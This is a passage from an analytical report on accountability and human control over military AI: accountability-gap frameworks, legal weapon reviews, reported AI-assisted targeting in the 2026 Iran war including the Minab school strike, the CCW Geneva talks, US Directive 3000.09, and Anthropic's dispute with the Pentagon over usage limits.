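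- A technical accountability gap exists if nobody can retrieve what the machine did. The army has kept neither the image nor the model, so no one can explain the score of 0.87.
- A socio-technical accountability gap exists if the information is there but the operators lack the skill to interpret it, or have no motive to try. An engineer could explain the score, but the analyst can't.
- A governance accountability gap exists if people could explain what they did but no institution makes them. The officer who allowed 20 seconds per target knows why, and nobody asks. Junior staff then have no protection when the failure was the institution's.

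Verdiesen and colleagues apply the framework to autonomous weapons and find that two of the middle blocks are empty. People still set the weapon's goal, but the weapon chooses its own means, so no one controls its particular actions while it runs. This leaves a socio-technical gap. A governance gap also exists because no independent institution monitors the weapon during use. The armed forces run the targeting process themselves, and a military court becomes involved only afterwards.

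Autonomy can't fully explain the lack of independent oversight or the lack of control after launch. No independent institution monitors the Dutch targeting process for ordinary bombs, and nobody controls an artillery shell in flight. But an autonomous weapon leaves more undecided at launch, since a gunner has at least chosen where the shell will land.

Verdiesen and colleagues leave the remedy to later work but suggest three possibilities: independent monitoring, better means of control for the operator, and a technical mechanism that controls the weapon's goal. Independent monitoring seems impractical for a single attack that lasts seconds, but it makes more sense over a campaign. In the earlier example, a monitor could not have saved the ambulance beside the radar, but could have reviewed the record that evening and halted the next morning's launches.

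### Learning over the life of a weapon

While Verdiesen and colleagues look for the people who can demand an explanation, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, concentrate on how experience with one version of a system should change the next. They describe four feedback loops that run at different speeds:

1. Governance, the slowest, produces laws, policies and principles.
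2. Design settles what the people and the machine will each do, and turns values such as safety into specific requirements.
3. Development builds the software, trains the staff, and tests them together.
4. Operation covers the final configuration, the use of the system, and feedback from its users.

Each slower loop sets limits for the faster ones and is adjusted according to their results. In one imagined case, drivers of car bombs keep attacking the gate of a military base in a city. The commander installs remotely activated guns that fire at a vehicle inside a marked zone once a guard has identified it as hostile. The guard could pick the wrong car, or the guns could hit a bystander. A legal review before installation specifies what the guard's screen must show and how the guns must behave if something fails. After a near miss, the army could retrain the guards, then redesign the screen,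 and eventually revise the rules.

Heijnen and colleagues point out that people often forget the period between development and use, when soldiers configure a finished system for a particular mission. In the lorry case, the army made the fatal choices during this period, when it set the threshold at 0.8 and took a model trained on desert footage into a forest. Heijnen and colleagues also warn against leaving moral choices to programmers by default. If the requirements don't specify how many false alarms are acceptable, whoever writes the code will have to decide.

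The proposal would do more to help an army learn than to hold anyone to account. An army could run all four loops conscientiously without telling the loggers' families anything. Heijnen and colleagues don't fix anyone's responsibilities in advance, because these depend on the methods each project selects. They also provide no forum with the power to impose consequences. They want lawyers, legislators and outside organisations to take part, but admit that these groups may lack the time and money and may worry about losing their independence. They were still developing the method using realistic cases, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents bad strikes.

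Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) take the widest view in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. They draw on Wiener's cybernetics to build a bow-tie-shaped map that connects control with ability, authority, responsibility and accountability, at scales from one person with one machine up to organisations, societies and the planet. One of their models for the small scale is a horse and its rider, who share control through reins, training and trust.

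Their best example of a slow loop correcting a fast one is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs, acting faster than any human trader could, helped set off a sudden fall in prices, and regulators responded with new rules. But market regulators can penalise a firm and demand its trading records, whereas victims of an air strike seldom have anyone with such powers on their side. A map on this scale is a useful reminder to look beyond the operator, but an investigator still needs a procedure for deciding whom to question.

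### Legal review of a weapon that changes

States are supposed to catch some problems before a weapon hurts anyone. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The disarmament group Article 36 is named after this provision.) Each state conducts its own review and has no duty to publish it. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

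A legal review works well for a rifle because the rifle will behave the same way ten years later, but software may change after the review. If lawyers had reviewed the model before it learned from hasty approvals, the version they examined would have ignored the loggers' lorry, while the version the army used would have recommended striking it.

Testing every new version takes a lot of work. Suppose reviewers want to be 95 per cent confident that a model wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles. If it makes no mistakes at all, the number of civilian vehicles they need to test, n, comes from

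0.999ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 3,000. An update that affects how the model recognises vehicles makes that result unreliable, so a model that changes every week needs a new test every week. The vehicles must also resemble those in the place where the army will use it, since 3,000 correct answers in the desert establish little about a forest.

Armies can reduce the problem by stopping a model from learning during a mission, as Miller suggests, and by storing every version. They also need a rule for which changes require a fresh review, and it should cover more than new software. If the army had kept the same model but lowered its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the lorry's original score of 0.72 would also have put it on the list. Moving the system from desert to forest should require a review too.

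It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. A state could argue that such software is neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare, in which case the state would have to review a missile but not the software that recommended its target.

### AI and targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much of this loop works in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in March, citing five people familiar with the matter, that both countries' forces were using the Maven targeting platform. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This is good evidence that AI helped with targeting in general, but its contribution to any particular strike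 is much harder to establish.

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, on the first day of the war, has received the most scrutiny. A week later, neither the United States nor Israel had claimed it, and an Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel knew of no Israeli strikes in the area. By 11 March, two unnamed American officials had told The Intercept that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). According to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, which an official said would include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

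On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles had killed 157 people at the school, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where 22 people died, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The role of AI in the Lamerd strike is unknown. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission can't bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

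Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, an Antiwar.com article, that the mission rejected the possibility that the missiles were aimed at the neighbouring military site and hit the school by accident. This may be compatible with what American officials have told reporters, which is that planners chose the building because old intelligence described it as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. In both accounts, the missiles hit what the planners aimed at. A criminal court would also have to decide what the planners knew about the building or chose not to check. The United States holds most of the evidence on that question.

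EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the most detailed claims about AI, which Bloomberg obtained from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. It also reported that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. It did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

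Even if all of this is accurate, it doesn't show that AI caused the strike. The label was wrong before Maven used it, and staff working by hand from the same records might have chosen the same building. Intelligence officers should check old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Maven may have made things worse by leaving less time for such checks, or by making an old entry look like a new recommendation. To find out, investigators would need to know what the staff saw on their screens, how long they spent on the site, and how they handled similar sites before they had Maven.

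The Pentagon may well have this information. Investigators submitted their findings on the Iran school strike to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published the findings or a release date.

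There were records, and somebody reviewed them. As far as the public can see, the loop failed at the forum, because the UN mission can't prosecute and the members of Congress who asked for the report hadn't received a public answer. The Pentagon may have corrected its databases without announcing it, but outsiders can't check that or tell how typical Minab was. An American monitoring group had counted more than 1,200 civilian deaths in Iran by March, according to ProPublica, while the UN mission's war-crimes findings against the United States concerned two strikes.

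One possible correction is to restore human checks that the Pentagon had cut. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike. Another possibility is more automation. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person, and that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative for AI agents. Such a comparison could plausibly have flagged the school, but someone would have needed the time and authority to act on the warning.

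## What states have agreed in Geneva about human control

No treaty specifies how much time or authority an army must give the person who could act on such a warning. Since 2014, diplomats have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states, to discuss whether autonomous weapons need such rules. In September 2026 they agreed on a detailed set of elements for a possible instrument. One element is that "control and human judgement" are needed. The previous draft had "human judgement and control", and delegations argued at length about the difference.

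### How the wording changed

The disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross still used it in *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026), but the texts states have agreed on use other words.

The Geneva meetings were informal until 2017, when states turned them into the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2019 the states agreed on a list of guiding principles. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) quotes the most relevant one, that "human responsibility" for decisions about using weapons "must be retained". Keeping a human responsible is a weaker requirement than keeping a human in control. An army can meet it, and start to create a moral crumple zone, by naming an officer as responsible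 for every launch, even if the officer can do little about what the weapon does next.

In 2023 the states asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text" and kept revising it. In 2025 its central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" made the demand easier for armed forces to accept, because a ship's gun on an empty sea could need less supervision than a drone over a town. But the phrase did not specify who decides what a given context requires. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025 delegations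 were still debating what it meant.

By July 2026 the draft report required "human judgement and control" and made clear that this didn't necessarily mean constant direct control. At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September, In den Bosch proposed reversing the order of "judgement" and "control".

### What the word order changes

The older phrase, "human judgement and control", requires both the judgement and the control to be human, while in the newer one, "control and human judgement", only the judgement clearly has to be. If a drone's software turns it back at the edge of its search area, that is human control under the older phrase because a person drew the boundary. Under the newer phrase, a state could argue that a boundary the software draws for itself, from its own estimate of where the fighting is, also counts as control.

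Pakistan objected to leaving "control" without the adjective "human", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that is not an official record. Its delegate said that only people can set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "control" alone "invites the reading" that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also wanted "judgement" to come before "control", because people first judge what the law requires and then use control to carry out that judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise urged states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

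Israel supported the change because it thought that pairing the two words encouraged people to read them as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement when they design and configure a weapon, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom supported the change for a different reason. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, some of which apply to the equipment itself, and that applying the law must remain a matter of human judgement.

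The British description is accurate, since a timer that disarms a weapon after an hour does limit it. But a person chose that time limit, so the older phrase could also have covered the timer. The word order matters less if another sentence specifies who exercises control, and In den Bosch's draft stated that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly". That sentence was enough for Greece to accept the new order. Canada and Norway preferred the old order but were willing to give it up if the rest of the passage kept its substance.

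### Whether a judgement before launch is enough

The second half of In den Bosch's sentence was more contentious. Under it, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with the law.

Pakistan feared that the determination would replace control, because a commander who concluded in good faith that the weapon would behave lawfully would meet the requirement even with little or no power to constrain it afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Norway thought a determination before activation would sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change.

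Israel objected to the same words for the opposite reason. It thought they might require a person to make a determination for each use of a weapon, which it believed the law of war does not require. It proposed deleting the words, so that the only condition would be a lawful result.

Ireland proposed replacement wording under which people don't need constant direct control, but must make the necessary judgements and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this still seemed to imply constant control, which contradicts autonomy. It added that air defence leaves only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. Norway, which wanted to add a reference to reassessment, read Ireland's wording more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply its outcome to the weapon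 at that moment.

Norway's reading answers most of Singapore's objection. Under that reading, a crew that switches a ship's guns to automatic must assess the surrounding airspace beforehand. If an airliner approaches, the crew must reassess and be able to switch the guns off. Nobody has to make a new judgement in the last three seconds before a missile hits. However, "throughout the operation" sounds broader than that, so a state worried about its air defences had some reason to want narrower wording.

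These positions lead to different conclusions about the earlier case of the munition sent against radars. The commander judged the whole area and the full two hours before launch, and the munition had no data link. Under In den Bosch's draft, the launch would meet the requirement if the commander made that judgement properly. Under Ireland's version, read literally, it would not, because the commander couldn't act on any later judgement. On Norway's reading, it depends on whether the law required a new judgement when the ambulance parked beside the radar. A defender of the launch could say that it didn't, since the commander didn't know about the ambulance. A critic could answer that an army shouldn't be able to avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that can't report back. Singapore's point about seconds doesn't help the defender, because two hours is enough time for somebody to notice an ambulance.

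The American position was closer to Ireland's than their voting records suggest. According to Pakistan's delegate, the United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but suspected that the United States took "giving effect" to mean only that personnel act with care.

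### The Red Cross and control over effects

The ICRC's delegate told the September session that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC regards this as existing law. The delegate added that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, and said that Switzerland, Ireland, France and others had made the same point that morning.

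By this standard, a gunner who can't recall a shell may still have enough control, because the gunner knows roughly where it will land and what it will do there. Users of an autonomous weapon could also have enough control if its search area is small, its flight is short and they know the place well. The ICRC therefore agrees with Wood that people can exercise control before launch. But it applies the standard to each attack separately, so a weapon that makes few mistakes over a whole campaign could still fail on a particular road.

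The July draft listed four kinds of measure for putting control into practice, as Human Rights Watch summarised them:

- Oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful and ethical.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area, the scale of the operation and the number of engagements.
- Assurance that only a person can change the target or the mission parameters.
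- The ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The ICRC wanted these measures to be the minimum for every autonomous weapon, and noted that they were already very general, with no maximum area or duration. Egypt and Bangladesh also opposed making them optional. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate", and Canada didn't regard them as cumulative obligations. In den Bosch proposed an introduction that Norway welcomed as making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording but could accept this too. Such wording helps diplomats reach consensus, but an officer can't easily tell from it whether a weapon must have an off switch.

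The Chair's revision also dropped the reference to the number of engagements, on the grounds that "scale of operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC were among those who asked for it to be restored. Norway suggested that a weapon should need new authorisation after a set number of strikes. This would be useful where one strike changes the scene for the next, for example when an ambulance comes for a wounded radar crew.

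The ICRC doesn't think existing law is enough. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additional rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces and armed groups to get hold of them.

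The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out attacks on vehicles like the requisitioned truck described earlier, which may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The restriction was in the rolling texts of May and December 2025 but was gone by July 2026. Restoring it would not protect the ambulance parked next to a military radar, because the radar would still be a military objective by nature.

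### The report of 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day of the session. Paragraph numbers changed during drafting. The four measures, for example, were in paragraph 36 of the July draft and paragraph 38 of the Chair's revision, and at least one seems to have been back in paragraph 36 by the final evening.

Paragraph 25 characterises these systems as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the operator. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record before the adoption that a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant. A weapon designed to destroy empty vehicles would therefore be included if it could kill people. He also explained that, under the exclusion for a "specific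 group of targets", a weapon can fall outside the characterisation if the attackers send it against a particular enemy formation that they have identified themselves.

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this excluded equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any of several sensors might find the target and any of several programs might check it, the components of the "weapon system" could differ from one strike to the next. In den Bosch maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones. If Sari is right, states that must review new weapons might have to review targeting software too, which would partly close the gap in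 legal review described earlier. The software that labelled the loggers' lorry would probably still fall outside the characterisation, unless the system it belonged to could also strike without anybody's approval.

In den Bosch presented the outcome a few days later to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specifies how people exercise them. This wording follows an American suggestion. Israel had wanted to mention only the law of war, while Pakistan and Bangladesh wanted a broader reference that would include state responsibility, among other matters. Norway thought the American wording meant much the same as the broader one, since it would include any human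 rights law that applies in armed conflict.

Turkey joined the consensus but put its own interpretation on the record. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey takes "must" in the text to mean only what each state's existing obligations require. Its own obligations are narrower than those of most European states because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. The stronger drafts, the July draft and Ireland's proposal, had also ruled out requiring constant control. Limiting the text to existing obligations has more practical effect, because a government that already considers itself compliant could endorse the whole report without changing what it does.

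The provisions on predictability may have weakened the most between the July draft and the adopted report. The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons whose operation is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also prohibited using a weapon if its users couldn't anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. In den Bosch's account of the adopted report includes prohibitions and measures to reduce risk, "underpinned by a requirement" that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Requiring understanding is weaker than requiring reliability, since a commander can understand that a weapon often picks the wrong vehicle. However, his oral summary may have left things out, and some of the July detail may have survived among the measures he mentioned only in general terms.

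The report also has a part on responsibility and accountability. A version from March 2026 included the principle that neither can be transferred to machines and, as Stop Killer Robots noted at the time, referred to a "chain of human command and control". In den Bosch did not mention any body outside a state's own forces that could question them after a strike. A chain of command can identify who owes an explanation, but it can't help a parliament or court that is waiting for an army to release its findings, as Congress was after the strike on the school in Minab.

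Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't fully reflect the progress states had made. Both still considered it a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". That seems generous, but the United States, Russia, China and Austria had all accepted the same text on a subject that had divided them for more than a decade.

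### Where states stood before the Review Conference

The report recommended that states use the Review Conference in November to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Russia welcomed the report and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It considers human control important for complying with the law of war, but thinks each state should decide what form that control takes. It sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. (The UN General Assembly had recognised in 2025 that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.) According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), the United States also preferred discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a treaty. Israel considers existing law sufficient,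 and Turkey doesn't want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument.

China took a middle position. It supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but its statement to the preparatory committee did not say whether the result should be binding.

European states were divided mainly over how fast to go. In September 2025, France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined a statement by 42 states that the draft was ready for negotiation, but the United Kingdom did not, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later, the British delegate welcomed the report and asked for a mandate with broad support. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in calling for 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft protocol in 2027. Austria argued that another round of discussion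 wouldn't resolve any of the issues the group had left open.

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". There were 163 votes in favour and 9 abstentions, and five states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea). The resolution left open whether the instrument should be binding, so states that voted for it didn't necessarily support a treaty. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98.

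A majority that size can pass a resolution in New York, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a mandate there. At least two of the governments that opposed negotiations have large armed forces and the technology to build these weapons.

### The November mandate

In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, drafted a compromise that kept the goal of a protocol but allowed an extra year. Løvold reports that states then discussed the draft in closed consultations. The Review Conference ran from 16 to 21 November. States agreed to give experts two years to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

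| Mandate | Task | Time | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | 30 days of meetings over three years | Left open |
| Proposed by seven states, October 2026 | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 | Protocol |
| Proposed by Schialer, October 2026 | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Protocol |
| Adopted in November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | Two years | Left open |

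People who called this progress were comparing the last row with the first. The group had spent three years collecting possible elements of an instrument, and now it would write the instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). AFP took a similar line in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

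People who called the outcome a collapse were comparing it with the two October proposals. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that talks on a treaty mandate broke down overnight because of Russian objections, leaving an instrument that "may not carry any legal obligations". Ziegler quotes a Swiss account that lists the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate. These reports are compatible, since Russia and the United States had both opposed binding rules for months. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome the lowest common denominator. Before the conference, it had urged states to reject any mandate for less than a protocol as a waste of resources.

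Both descriptions fit the facts, but the second is better supported on the question that matters most to a treaty's supporters, who wanted a commitment to binding rules and did not get one. The new mandate is an advance on the old one because it doesn't rule out a protocol, but the states that kept the word out of the mandate in November can do so again when the experts finish their work.

The CCW's record isn't encouraging either. Its most recent protocol dates from 2003 and covers explosives left behind after a war. According to the Guardian, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but Russia has already called other forums counterproductive. A treaty from another forum could be stricter because its opponents would have no veto, but it would bind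 only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out. For those countries, their own governments' rules will continue to matter more than anything agreed in Geneva.

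## United States policy and the conditions set by AI suppliers

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. In 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, moved to exclude the AI company Anthropic from its systems after the company insisted on limits that included a ban on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare.

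### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which CSIS published before the 2023 reissue, points out that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that had never appeared in department policy. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the reissue mostly clarified the procedure and imposed no major new limits.

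Officials have added to the confusion. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a colonel who told reporters in 2021 that his counter-drone office had no authority to take the human out of the loop. Three years later, the department's chief AI officer said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that operators don't have to control a weapon constantly, but they and whoever authorises its use must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. A gunner who approves every shot could meet this standard, and so could a commander who chooses the area, time and target profile and then lets the weapon search.

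The more specific design duties require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These duties address the problem Wiener described, in which an operator can stop a machine but can't tell that it is going wrong. The Patriot screen that misled its crew in 2003 would have been hard to defend under them. But the directive doesn't clearly require an off switch that works after launch. The radar-hunting munition in the earlier example has no data link, and its makers could argue that letting the crew disarm it on the ground satisfies the directive.

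An autonomous weapon must also pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before the forces field it. Several kinds of system avoid this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people.
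- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, on the same condition.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Cyber weapons are exempt too, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

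The exemption for defensive weapons covers systems much like the Patriot and Aegis. Militaries have decades of experience with these, which is a fair reason not to treat each one as new, but that experience includes the Patriot's shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to stretch. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones are allowed to hunt for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, they are choosing targets much as an autonomous weapon would. The directive doesn't specify how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets, so an army has some room to label such a swarm semi-autonomous and skip the review.

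### The pending update and the new command

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which expired on 3 September, and required a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. There is also no public sign that the department has suspended the whole directive, though it could have waived the review for a particular weapon without outsiders knowing. Human Rights Watch has urged the department to make these reviews transparent and limit the waivers.

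The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but one of its definitions could make the directive stricter. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this describes a feedback loop with a person in charge, and the radar-hunting munition would not meet the definition from the moment of launch. Officials could avoid that result by counting changes to the next launch as corrective action.

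The memorandum also says that commanders and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable". The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as placing accountability for AI in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But the obligations in that paragraph concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of Americans. The paragraph doesn't mention people abroad whom a weapon might wrongly strike. Their protection depends on the law of war and the department's other rules.

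A reorganisation may affect who answers for these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and each service will set up a component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). In an internal memo, the target for the command to begin operating is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If its commander became responsible for training and doctrine across the services, Congress would know whom to summon about a rule that gives analysts 20 seconds per target. The officer who launches a weapon would still answer for that attack.

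According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), the command's announced purpose is to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. A general whose success depends on fielding weapons quickly is badly placed to judge whether they are ready, so the senior review would matter more under this arrangement.

### DiNapoli's standard and the case for flexibility

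Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the department to stop evaluating AI by where a human stands in relation to "the loop". Besides the familiar problem that people define the loop differently, he objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement and leaves out earlier decisions. It therefore encourages officials to add a person to the process and consider the problem solved.

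DiNapoli would make meaningful human control the guiding standard for target development, selection and engagement. People could exercise that control in different ways at different stages, and he thinks the department already applies such a standard, though disjointedly. The proposal is probably most useful because it covers target development. Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets, as Maven reportedly did with the school in Minab.

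The department defends its flexible wording by arguing that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN said in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. A minimum strict enough for a busy air route would needlessly restrict a ship's guns over empty sea.

This is a good argument against one rule for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why the department should be the only judge of what is appropriate. Replacing one phrase with another won't help much, since Just Security finds "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous. A rule could stay flexible and still be possible to break. For example, each programme could have to state in advance what a commander must know before launch, how long that knowledge stays reliable, and who can stop the weapon. The answers would differ between a ship's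 gun and a drone, and an inspector could check both. DiNapoli offers a baseline test of his own, but he proposes it for department policy, so a later secretary could drop it unless Congress made it law. (In Geneva, the United States opposes binding rules altogether.)

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. By January 2026, the company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

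In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

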